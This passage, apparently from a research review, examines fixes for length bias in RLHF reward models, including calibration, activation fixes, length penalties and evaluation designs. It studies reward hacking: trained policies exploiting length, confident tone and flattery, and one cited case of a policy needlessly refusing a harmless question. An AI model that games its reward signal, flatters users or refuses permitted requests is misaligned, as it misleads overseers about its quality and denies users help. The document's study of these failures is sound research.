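To estimate $b$, they collected many scored answers and fitted a smooth curve of reward against length. At each length, the method fits a straight line to a fixed fraction of the answers, giving more weight to those of similar length and less to outliers. Subtracting the curve from the scores leaves an estimate of the true reward. Calibrating 300,000 answers took about 30 seconds on one processor.

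The method assumes that longer answers are on average no better than shorter ones. If they are better, the curve reflects some real difference in quality, and the calibration removes that difference.

Huang and colleagues reported gains in several tests. Applying a fixed length penalty before calibration raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. Calibration alone reduced the average absolute rank correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023. To test policies, they scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts and used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for DPO. Using calibrated rather than uncalibrated scores raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and about 7 points for Gemma 2 9B.

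Some of the evidence didn't depend on GPT-4's verdicts. DPO lowered the policies' average score on eight standard benchmarks, in one case from 63.69 to 55.28, and calibration made the drop smaller. People didn't compare the policies' answers in any of the tests.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

The correlation that Huang and colleagues brought close to zero is pooled across answers to all prompts, but best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning depend on differences between answers to the same prompt. The pooled correlation can differ from the correlation within each prompt when some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores.

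Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a factual question and two answers to a request for an explanation. It scores both explanations higher than either answer to the factual question.

| Prompt | Tokens | Reward | Reward after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| A | 200 | 1.2 | −0.48 |
| B | 300 | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| B | 400 | 3.2 | −0.16 |

The pooled correlation between reward and length is 0.93, and a straight line fitted to the four points rises by 0.84 for every 100 tokens. Most of that rise comes from the difference between the two prompts. For each prompt, the longer answer scores only 0.2 higher.

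Subtracting the line brings the pooled correlation to exactly zero, but it also takes 0.84 from the longer answer's 0.2 lead, so the shorter answer now leads by 0.64. A slight bias toward longer answers has become a stronger bias toward shorter ones, while the audit statistic suggests there is none. Subtracting each prompt's average length and reward before fitting the line would avoid this. The slope would then be 0.2 per 100 tokens, and the two answers to each prompt would end up with equal rewards.

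### The best-of-64 test

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this problem in five reward models. They generated 64 answers to each prompt with Llama 3.2 1B, fitted the calibration on one set of prompts, and tested it on 512 other prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 math problems from GSM8K. For each prompt, they selected the answer that each reward model scored highest, once with calibration and once without. A length-controlled win rate above 50% means the judge preferred the answers selected with calibration.

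They tested a second fix, from *One Bias After Another*, in the same way. It removes a direction in the reward model's internal activations that distinguishes long from short answers to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, before → after calibration | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, activation fix | GSM8K accuracy, before → after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
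| Allen Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

The correlations in the table are for AlpacaEval. Calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. All three Skywork models switched from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones, as in the invented example. The Allen model already favored shorter answers to the same prompt, and calibration strengthened that preference.

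On GSM8K, calibration had the opposite effect on most models. It made the four newer ones favor longer solutions more than before, which means it had estimated that reward fell with length and so added reward for longer solutions. The estimated trend was probably negative because harder problems have longer solutions and get lower scores. The direction of the error therefore depended on which prompts the researchers used to fit the curve.

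Calibration had little effect on quality. The win rates averaged 49.7%, and all were within 1.8 points of 50%. Lamparth and colleagues treat the results for the Allen model and Skywork Qwen3 8B as significant losses, but their significance tests seem too lenient. They also mark 50.4% as significantly above 50%, which implies a standard error of about 0.2 points. With 512 independent wins and losses, the standard error would be 2.2 points. It would be smaller if the same response was often picked with and without calibration, but it would fall to 0.2 only if the picks differed on fewer than 1% of prompts. With a standard error of 2.2 points, all five results are compatible with no effect.

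The Allen model's lower accuracy on GSM8K is better evidence of harm, because it doesn't depend on a judge. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, so about 29 more of the 807 selected solutions were wrong. Accuracy changed by 0.6 points or less for the other four reward models.

The test therefore didn't reproduce the large original gains, but it also doesn't show that the calibration usually makes answers worse. Huang and colleagues trained policies with DPO and compared them with GPT-4 Turbo, while Lamparth and colleagues selected answers from a much smaller model without training it. The reward models also differed. Huang and colleagues found that calibration helped most when a reward model was strongly biased, and the newer models in the best-of-64 test had only weak within-prompt preferences to remove. DeBERTa had the strongest preference, and calibration reduced it, but the win rate was still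 only 50.4%.

Lamparth and colleagues also didn't tune the strength of the calibration; they subtracted the whole fitted curve. Huang and colleagues, who let users subtract more or less of it, report that RewardBench accuracy was highest at about 1.4 times the curve, but that setting would push the Skywork models even further toward short answers on AlpacaEval. A weaker correction might have worked better. Without trying several strengths, nobody can tell whether the calibration subtracted too much or removed information about quality. The length-controlled win rate can shift when a fix changes the length of the selected answers, so Lamparth and colleagues also rely on the within-prompt correlations.

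The activation fix did better, with win rates above 50% for four of the five reward models. It also moved the within-prompt correlation between reward and length toward zero for all five on AlpacaEval. This is probably because it learns from long and short answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't bias it. A pooled statistic could have given the opposite impression. In *One Bias After Another*, the overall correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for one reward model after the correction.

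Only DeBERTa's win rate, 54.4%, is close to two standard errors above 50% (one standard error is 2.2 points). DeBERTa's GSM8K accuracy also rose, from 32.8% to 36.4%, but accuracy hardly changed for the three Skywork models. For the Allen model, the fix won only 46.2% of comparisons, worse than calibration did. The studies share an author, Daniel Fein, so this isn't independent confirmation of the fix.

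### Gains that held up

The fix in *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen et al., 2023) has the most varied support. Its win rates over the unmodified policy were 57.5% with human raters, 59.6% with GPT-4 and 61.4% with AlpacaFarm's judge, or gains of 0.30, 0.39 and 0.46 in log-odds. If these differences aren't noise, the log-odds gain was about 30% larger with GPT-4 and 50% larger with AlpacaFarm's judge than with human raters. All three evaluators favored the fixed policy, so a quirk of one judge can't easily explain the result, though a feature that people and models both overrate could have contributed.

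Bu and colleagues' adaptive method starts from the idea that some questions deserve longer answers. Like *ODIN*, it separates a quality score $r^Q$ from a length score $r^L$. Instead of discarding the length score, it multiplies it by a weight that depends on the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + g(x)\,r^L(x,y)$$

A small output layer learns $g(x)$ along with the rest of the reward model. The weight can be large for a request such as "explain like I'm five" and close to zero for a narrow factual question.

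The resulting policy won 0.37 of comparisons with the unmodified policy and lost 0.28. Its answers were 13% shorter, so a judge that preferred longer answers would have put it at a disadvantage. It won more often than it lost both on prompts where people had chosen the longer answer and on those where they had chosen the shorter one. But about 320 prompts are needed for a gap of 0.09 to reach two standard errors, and Bu and colleagues tested only one policy model on one dataset, without human raters.

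Their audit results suggest that the advantage may not carry over to every model. With Vicuna-7B, the adaptive reward model was more accurate on WebGPT than the ordinary one (63.2% versus 62.2%). With Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-13B, it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, though still better than *ODIN* and balanced data.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) later used Shen and colleagues' method and the adaptive method as baselines on AlpacaEval, and reported that its own method had the best length-controlled win rate. This result doesn't show that the older methods lost their advantage over an unmodified reward model.

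FiMi-RM, from Zhao and colleagues, drops the assumption that the bias grows in proportion to length. It first trains an ordinary reward model, bias included. A small second network then sees only the length of an answer and learns to predict the reward model's score as well as it can. Finally, the reward model continues training with a penalty on the correlation between its score $r$ and this prediction $\hat r$:

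$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}} + \big|\rho(r,\hat r)\big|$$

The two networks alternate every eight steps, so the prediction tracks the remaining length bias. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the learned curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened. A fixed penalty per token would keep lowering the reward beyond that point, where little bias was left to remove.

FiMi-RM beat the ordinary reward model by 2.1 to 4.3 points in length-controlled win rate. Its raw win rate was also higher in all four settings, by 1.8 to 5.6 points, with answers 16% to 31% shorter. The raw gains don't depend on the length correction being accurate, and a judge that favors longer answers would have understated them. Policies trained with FiMi-RM also scored 1.6 points higher than those trained with the ordinary reward model on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow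 explicit instructions.

Overall audit accuracy would not have shown most of this improvement. For Qwen, it fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. Accuracy rose from 56.9% to 65.7% where people had chosen the shorter answer, and fell from 80.7% to 73.6% where they had chosen the longer one.

The test was also mild, because selecting from eight answers or running DPO once on 8,000 pairs puts far less pressure on a reward model than long reinforcement learning does. Zhao and colleagues avoided PPO because it is resource-intensive and sensitive to settings. They didn't use human raters or measure confidence. No other group appears to have retested FiMi-RM since they published it in July 2026.

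### Few cases of people overruling a judge

Human raters have contradicted an LLM judge about a particular fix in very few published cases. People and judges agreed on the winner for *ODIN* and for Shen and colleagues' method. Bu, Huang, Zhao and their colleagues didn't ask people to compare their policies, and neither did Lamparth and colleagues in the best-of-64 test. Contradictions are therefore rare mostly because there are few human studies, so their rarity is little evidence that judges are reliable.

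The closest case is a study by Shen and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, that fine-tuned a reward model to respond more consistently to contrasting instructions. The model's accuracy on preference tests changed by at most one point, but human raters found the policy trained with it more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%. Anyone judging the fix by that accuracy alone would have dismissed it. The study used a single training run, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

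The table lists the evidence for each fix, with win rates from LLM judges unless it says otherwise.

| Fix | Evidence in its favor | Re-evaluation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-balanced data | Length correlation 0.51 → −0.11 | Bu and colleagues: 0.25 wins, 0.45 losses | Reversed; short answers probably lost content |
| *ODIN* | Higher win score at similar length, with GPT-4 and human raters | Bu and colleagues: 0.28 to 0.31; Kim and colleagues: 12.19% against 18.97%; Zhao and colleagues: gains of 0.4 to 3.1 points | Mixed; tuning and batch size may matter |
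| Length-penalized DPO | Shorter answers | Summarization win rate about 0.56 → 0.45 at one setting | Disputed significance |
| Post-hoc calibration | Gains of about 9.5 and 7 points after DPO | Lamparth and colleagues: 48.2% to 51.2% in best-of-64 | Shrank; untuned, with different reward models |
| Activation fix | Within-prompt correlation closer to zero | Lamparth and colleagues: above 50% for four of five reward models | Mostly small gains; shared author |
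| *Loose lips sink ships* | 57.5% with human raters, 59.6% and 61.4% with judges | Baseline in one later paper | Held across three evaluators |
| Adaptive length weight | 0.37 wins, 0.28 losses, shorter answers | Baseline in one later paper | Held in developers' tests |
| FiMi-RM | Gains of 2.1 to 4.3 points, shorter answers | None | Held in developers' tests |

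## When a fix moves the exploitation to another feature

Bias substitution occurs when a fix suppresses one exploited feature but training pushes the policy toward another. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made answers more confident and less accurate, and they proved that scores on an audit set can't rule out bias substitution. Nobody knows how common it is, because papers that propose a fix rarely measure features the fix doesn't target.

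### Why suppressing one feature changes others

Surface features tend to occur together. For example, a long answer has room for caveats, so shortening it may remove them and make the answer sound more certain. Many surface features also carry some information about quality, so a reward model trained on human choices learns to reward several at once, and a fix that removes one leaves the others.

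The earlier estimate of how much training changes a feature assumed that features were uncorrelated. Lamparth and colleagues work through a simple case without that assumption. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the features of the starting policy's answers follow a joint normal distribution. Training then changes the average of feature $j$ by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k g_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_j, f_k)$$

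where $g_k$ is the reward model's weight on feature $k$. If a fix removes feature 1 from the reward, the average of feature $j$ in the trained policy's answers changes by

$$-\frac{g_1\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_1, f_j)}{\beta}$$

although the reward model's weight on feature $j$ is the same as before.

Suppose length and confidence both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.5 in the starting policy's answers, and $g_1$ and $\beta$ are both 1. Removing the reward for length shortens the trained policy's answers by one standard deviation and raises their confidence by half a standard deviation, because rewarding length had been lowering confidence. If the correlation were positive, removing the reward would lower confidence instead. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as "redirection", so the term includes cases in which a fix reduces two biases at once.

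Removing one exploited feature from the reward can also strengthen the incentive to exploit another. Many training programs divide rewards by their standard deviation in each batch to keep learning stable. If length and confidence are independent and each account for half the variance in reward, removing the effect of length shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of 1.41. Dividing by this smaller number makes the reward for sounding confident 41% larger than it was before the fix.

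Evidence suggests that real features are correlated in this way. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users decided that they had. Answers that sided with the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than answers that did not, after controlling for the model and the post. A penalty on length could therefore favor flattery. But when the researchers asked the same models for a one-word verdict, they found no reliable link with length, so the correlation depends on how the question is asked.

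The debiased reward model OffsetBias may be a related case. Its preference for lists grew as its preference for bold text shrank, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train a policy against it.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

To test for substitution in a trained policy, Lamparth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. The reward came from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus a length penalty:

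$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

They trained with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. Every run lasted 600 steps and used the same KL penalty ($\beta = 0.02$).

| Average over four seeds | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | about 0.61 | about 0.61 |
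| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty made answers 17% shorter with no apparent loss on MMLU, but the policy answered about a quarter fewer TriviaQA questions correctly, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Someone who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Tests of sycophancy showed no significant difference.

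The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, which excludes the 0.56 measured without the penalty. However, Lamparth and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which tends to make them too narrow when there are only four runs. If the interval reflects differences between seeds, a standard correction for the small number of runs widens it to roughly 0.2 to 0.6, which includes 0.56. Accuracy fell and the confidence scores became less informative, but more seeds would make the result much more certain.

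It is also unclear whether the policy was exploiting confidence. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models give higher scores to the confident wording that remains. But accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by only 4, so most of the added overconfidence came from the drop in accuracy. A policy that writes less before answering may make more mistakes even if the reward model's scores don't depend on tone. Repeating the experiment with such a reward model would help separate the two explanations.

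The penalty was strong, since at $\lambda = 8$ an answer 34 tokens shorter gains 2.7 points of reward. In the reward model's own score, a lead that large corresponds to a predicted 94% chance that a labeler prefers the answer. Milder penalties may do less damage. The experiment also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, with a single judge grading the open-ended answers. It shows that a length penalty can have this side effect but provides little evidence of how often this happens.

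### Refusals that a length penalty left in place

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, found exploitation that survived a length penalty. They trained policies with PPO and adjusted the reward by

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is a running average of the spread of rewards and $N$ is 250 tokens for dialogue. An answer of 125 tokens gains half of $\sigma$, and one of 500 tokens loses all of it.

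The penalized policy's win rate still fell late in training, though less sharply than ordinary PPO's. Miao and colleagues attributed the drop to excessive caution. In one of their general examples of reward hacking, a policy responded to a harmless question by refusing to discuss self-harm and then giving advice on exercise, sleep and diet.

Lamparth and colleagues cite this result as an unnamed case of substitution, but it is weaker evidence than their own experiment. The refusals may have been just as common without the penalty, in which case the fix reduced one kind of exploitation without changing the other. To show that exploitation moved, researchers would need to find more needless refusals with the penalty than without it after the same amount of training.

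Miao and colleagues proposed a fix that targets the policy's internal activations rather than a surface feature of its answers. They define energy loss as the sum of the absolute values of the activations entering the policy's final layer, minus the same sum for the activations leaving it. Energy loss rose during PPO, and most on answers that GPT-4 classified as hacking. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer's energy loss differs from the starting model's.

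On AlpacaFarm's prompts, the resulting policy beat the length-penalized one according to all three evaluators. It won 58% and lost 16% of comparisons with GPT-4 as judge, 56% and 21% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 54% and 17% with two human experts. Because the evaluators agreed, a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the result. But a fix that targets an internal signal can still change surface features. GPT-4 classified an answer as hacking if it was irrelevant, needlessly cautious or repetitive, so it would miss a policy that had become overconfident.

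### Five outcomes of a fix

Lamparth and colleagues classify a fix by comparing a policy optimized against the original reward model with one optimized against the repaired model. They look at changes in true quality and in off-target features, which are features that the fix doesn't aim at and that don't themselves contribute to quality.

| Outcome | True quality | Off-target features |
|---|---|---|
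| Clean success | Rises | No change |
| Success with drift | Rises | At least one changes |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

A fix that improves answers overall but introduces a new bias is easily mistaken for one that only improves them. The bias offsets some of the improvement, and the next round of training may strengthen it.

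Overcorrection can have two causes. The fix may subtract too much, in which case a weaker version would work. Or the feature may have carried real information, as length does when a question needs a long answer, in which case even a weak correction lowers quality somewhat. Trying the fix at several strengths can distinguish these causes. The result of Bu and colleagues' test of length-balanced data looks like overcorrection, but Lamparth and colleagues point out that it could be substitution, because nobody measured other features or tried a partial correction.

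The classes are an imperfect test in practice because they depend on averages. A policy that became overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones could appear unchanged. Useful features are also hard to distinguish from useless ones. More confidence is an improvement when it is warranted, so a rise in average confidence means little without a measure of correctness.

Averages in real data almost never stay exactly the same, so researchers have to decide how small a change to ignore. Lamparth and colleagues suggest ignoring changes smaller than the margin of error. A small study has wide margins, so it can report no drift only because it measured confidence too imprecisely. A study that tests many features can instead report drift where there is none. If ten unchanged features are each tested at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false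 alarm is about 40%.

### Why an audit set can't separate the outcomes

The outcome of a fix depends on the answers the starting policy tends to write, which may be quite different from those in the audit set. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no score computed from an audit set can always distinguish the outcomes.

Their proof changes only the starting policy and keeps the audit set, the reward model and the fix the same. The proxy reward is the sum of true quality and two useless features, here called length and confidence. The fix removes length from the reward. The table uses invented correlations for four starting policies. It sets every standard deviation and $\beta$ to 1 and assumes that confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

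| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Clean success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Success with drift |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The changes come from applying the feature-removal formula to confidence and then to quality. In each row, the fix also shortens answers by one standard deviation, as intended. All four cases have the same audit answers, scores and features, so accuracy and every other audit statistic match. The answers' true quality is also the same, so knowing it wouldn't help tell the cases apart.

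The theorem shows that the same audit evidence can occur with any of the four outcomes. It doesn't show that the outcomes are equally likely or that audit scores are useless. It also depends on the audit answers coming from a source other than the starting policy, as they do in most benchmarks. If the answers came from that policy, researchers could measure the correlations in the table and, in principle, estimate the optimized policy's behavior by giving each answer a weight of $e^{r/\beta}$. But at the $\beta$ of 0.02 in the GRPO experiment, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by $e^{50}$, so a few answers would determine the estimate.

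Accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores, even when the starting policy is fixed. It depends only on which answer scores higher, so doubling every score doesn't change it. But doubling the scores affects the policy in the same way as halving $\beta$, which makes optimization stronger. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, sometimes in an unexpected direction. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, the spread grew by 26% because the removed feature had partly canceled the others. At the same $\beta$, a policy trained after such a fix is also more heavily optimized, and any harm may come from the stronger optimization.

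The choice of audit set can also change what the fix does, because many methods use the audit set to estimate how much to subtract. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that depended on the square of the targeted feature, so its slope varied with the feature's value. They estimated the correction on two audit sets that differed only in the feature's average value. On one set, the estimated weight was 1.0, and the correction lowered quality by 0.10. On the other, the weight was −1.4, and the correction raised quality by 0.14. Post-hoc calibration showed a similar dependence in the best-of-64 test, where it pushed most reward models in opposite directions on AlpacaEval and GSM8K.

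Researchers still use audit scores to develop fixes. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives some training comparisons more weight than others to make a reward model less biased. It tries a range of settings and selects one by its results on RM-Bench. It reports that accuracy rose by 14.2 points (±1.2 across seeds) on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. This is good evidence that style misleads the reward model less on this benchmark, though choosing the setting on the same benchmark may have inflated the figure somewhat. The gain alone is consistent with any of the five outcomes for a policy.

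### How well audit accuracy predicts a policy's quality

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how informative audit accuracy is in practice, using the ten reward models whose correlations appeared earlier (0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for reinforcement learning). (They are not the Wen and colleagues who studied misled raters.) They trained all ten from Llama 3 8B Instruct and varied them by randomly flipping different shares of the training labels. Each model then served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies.

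For each pair, they optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, and calculated

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average gold score and $\pi_0$ the starting policy. A value of 0.8 means that the proxy delivered 80% of the gain available from the gold model.

Proxies with similar accuracy often led to policies of quite different quality, and the most accurate proxy didn't reliably produce the best policy. Under PPO, the policy trained with the most accurate proxy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, about what it would get by always ranking second. For math prompts, accuracy correlated at 0.61 with the outcome of best-of-$n$ selection but only 0.15 with that of PPO.

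Testing the reward models on the starting policy's own answers didn't consistently help. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-$n$, from 0.75 to 0.64. The source of the audit answers can still matter, because optimization moves a policy away from the answers it used to write. When Wen and colleagues varied the quality of the test answers, PPO's results correlated best with accuracy on pairs of high-ranked and middling answers. For best-of-$n$, which optimizes less aggressively, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. Accuracy seems to be most informative when it is measured across the range of answers the policy will reach.

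These correlations probably make audit accuracy look like a better predictor than it is. Random label flips make reward models noisier, but real reward models also differ in which features they overrate. Two equally accurate models can favor different features, such as length and confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

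### What measurements of trained policies add

Measuring the optimized policies resolves the ambiguity described by the impossibility theorem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that knowing the true quality and the off-target features of both policies' answers is enough to assign a fix to the correct class. The proof is short because these quantities define the classes. For example, a fix is a clean success by definition if quality rose and the off-target features did not change.

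The theorem assumes that researchers can observe true quality, but their original problem was that they can't. In practice, they have to use a judge, a gold model or human raters, and the biases of these evaluators affect the results. If a judge overrates confidence, for example, substitution can look like success with drift. Reporting the change in confidence would still help, because readers could see that the gain might depend on how the judge treats a confident tone.

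The accuracy loss in the GRPO experiment is more convincing because it comes from a test with known answers, which is less prone to this problem. But that test, TriviaQA, covers only factual questions. A length penalty might make a policy worse at trivia but better at answering everyday requests briefly, and no single accuracy score would show whether users were better off overall.

The theorem also assumes that researchers know every relevant feature. If they measure length, confidence and sycophancy, they can rule out drift in those three, but the policy may have learned to add citations or emojis. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

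### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to establish clean success. They divided them as follows:

- Five have evidence that true quality fell in at least one setting.
- Twelve report a gain in the quality of the policy's answers but don't report changes across a stated set of off-target features.
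- Thirteen don't measure the effect of the fix on the quality of a policy's answers.

The survey's five apparent failures don't show that a sixth of published fixes fail. For two of them, the works by Singhal and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues, Lamparth and colleagues point to length-balanced data, but Bu and colleagues used such data only as a baseline. The significance of the drop in Park and colleagues' length-penalized DPO is disputed. The other two are post-hoc calibration and the activation fix, for which the best-of-64 test gave mixed evidence.

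For the twelve works with a measured gain, clean success, success with drift and harmful substitution all remain possible. Substitution is possible because the evaluator that measured the gain is imperfect. The standard is demanding, so the evidence within this group could vary a great deal. Even a human study that compares policies at equal length, as *ODIN*'s did, wouldn't meet the standard without also measuring other features. For the other thirteen works, the survey offers no evidence either way about the quality of a policy's answers.

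According to Lamparth and colleagues, none of the surveyed works measured how confident a trained policy's answers were, although a length penalty is likely to change that confidence. Researchers can measure it with little effort by asking the policy to state its confidence, as Leng and colleagues did.

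## Evaluation designs that separate quality from moved exploitation

A higher win rate can come from better answers, but it can also come from lighter optimization, longer answers, a newly exploited feature or an error the evaluator shares with the reward model. No single measurement rules out all of these other explanations, so researchers need to combine several.

### Comparing policies at several levels of pressure

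Lamparth and colleagues advise researchers to optimize the same starting policy against the original and the repaired reward model, using best-of-$n$ selection or a short reinforcement learning run. Testing one level of optimization isn't enough, because a fix that only slows optimization looks good against an overtrained baseline. To rule this out, researchers can train policies on both reward models under several KL penalties and compare the best policy from each. They should choose the best policies on one set of prompts and compare them on another, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Comparing answers of similar length at each level of optimization also rules out length as the explanation.

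This takes little compute with best-of-$n$ selection, because 64 answers to each prompt also provide the data for every smaller $n$. However, best-of-64 reaches a divergence of only about 3.2, so it can miss exploitation that appears late in reinforcement learning. Training a policy for every combination of two reward models, four penalties and four random seeds takes 32 runs.

### Reward scale, strength and starting policy

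A fix can change the spread of the reward model's scores, and with it the strength of optimization. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of answers before and after the fix. Let $\alpha$ be the old standard deviation divided by the new one. Training on the new scores with a penalty of $\beta$ has the same optimum as rescaling them to the old spread and training with a penalty of $\alpha\beta$.

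If the standard deviation falls from 2.0 to 1.6, for example, $\alpha$ is 1.25, and a penalty of 0.05 acts like one of 0.0625. The policy trained with the fix therefore stays closer to its starting point, which could explain a gain over an overtrained baseline. Training it with a penalty of $\beta/\alpha = 0.04$ brings the effective penalty back to 0.05.

This check takes almost no effort. The spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt is the more relevant figure. If the training program divides rewards by their standard deviation in each batch, researchers also need to record the spread during training, because it changes with the policy.

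A second check applies the fix at partial strength:

$$r_c(x,y) = r(x,y) - c\,g\,f(x,y), \qquad 0 \le c \le 1$$

Here $f$ is the targeted feature and $g$ is the reward model's estimated reliance on it. Results at several strengths $c$ distinguish a fix that subtracts too much from one that removes useful information. Testing another strength requires only recalculating from existing scores with best-of-$n$, but it requires new training runs with reinforcement learning. As with the KL penalties, the best strength needs to be confirmed on new prompts.

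Whether a fix works can also depend on the starting policy, as the impossibility proof shows. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two policies from different model lineages and reporting the results separately. They cite *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2026), which found that high audit scores can fail to carry over to PPO when the reward model and the policy have different lineages. Testing a second policy doubles the amount of training, and a fix that works with both may still fail with a third.

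The data used to estimate the correction can also change the outcome. Lamparth and colleagues suggest estimating the correction once from human labels and once from an LLM's labels, then training a policy with each version. If only one policy improves, whether the correction works depends on the source of the labels.

### Features the fix doesn't target

To detect exploitation that has moved, researchers have to measure features of the optimized policies' answers other than the one a fix targets. Lamparth and colleagues ask for length, confidence and sycophancy at a minimum. Formatting and refusals also belong on the list, given how earlier fixes went wrong. An average is hard to interpret alone, so this constructed list pairs each measurement with a companion.

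| Feature | Measurement | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens per answer | Win rate at matched length |
| Formatting | Counts of bold phrases, headings, list items and emojis | Readers' choice between formatted and plain versions |
| Confidence | Stated confidence on questions with known answers | Accuracy on the same questions |
| Agreement with the user | Share of correct answers abandoned when the user wrongly objects | Share of wrong answers corrected when the user rightly objects |
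| Refusals | Share of harmless requests refused | Share of harmful requests refused |

A policy that never changes its answer would score perfectly on the agreement measurement but fail the companion measurement, so using both keeps such a policy from being mistaken for an honest one.

Counting tokens and formatting takes almost no extra work, but the other measurements require a few hundred to a few thousand extra answers. Small samples can miss important changes. If two policies each refuse about 5% of 500 harmless requests, the standard error of the difference between their refusal rates is about 1.4 percentage points, so a rise from 5% to 7% would be hard to distinguish from noise. Researchers should decide in advance how large a change would matter and collect enough answers to detect it. Lamparth and colleagues don't correct for testing many features at once, because they would rather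 raise a false alarm than miss a substitution.

No list of features to measure is complete. Tools that search a reward model for biases can suggest additions, but researchers still have to measure them in the trained policy's answers. Even if every measured feature stays unchanged, the results support only a claim of "no substitution within the measured panel", as Lamparth and colleagues put it.

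When a fix changes neither quality nor any measured feature, the KL divergence between the policies with and without the fix helps explain why. A divergence near zero means the fix had almost no effect, while a large one means the answers changed in some way that nobody measured.

### Evaluators with different errors

A judge or gold model can share the reward model errors that the policy learned to exploit. At least one evaluator should therefore differ from the reward model in training data, model family and annotators, and should not use the rubric that defined the reward. These differences make shared errors less likely but don't rule them out, so it helps to measure how often the evaluator and the reward model err on the same responses.

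One way to do this, constructed here, uses pairs of answers from the optimized policies in which exactly one answer is correct. Let $p_R$ be the share of pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, $p_J$ the share that the judge ranks wrongly, and $p_{RJ}$ the share that both do. The correlation between their errors is

$$\phi = \frac{p_{RJ} - p_R\,p_J}{\sqrt{p_R(1-p_R)\,p_J(1-p_J)}}$$

Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, the reward model is wrong on 300, the judge on 200, and both on 140. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 60. The correlation between their errors is 0.44. The judge is wrong on 47% of the pairs the reward model gets wrong and on 9% of the rest.

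A high correlation doesn't prove a shared bias, because some pairs are difficult for any evaluator. Researchers should also check which policy benefits from the judge's errors. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, each with one answer from each policy, and each policy is right in half of them. If 135 of the judge's 200 errors favor the fixed policy and 65 favor the unfixed one, the judge gives the fixed policy a 57% win rate instead of the correct 50%.

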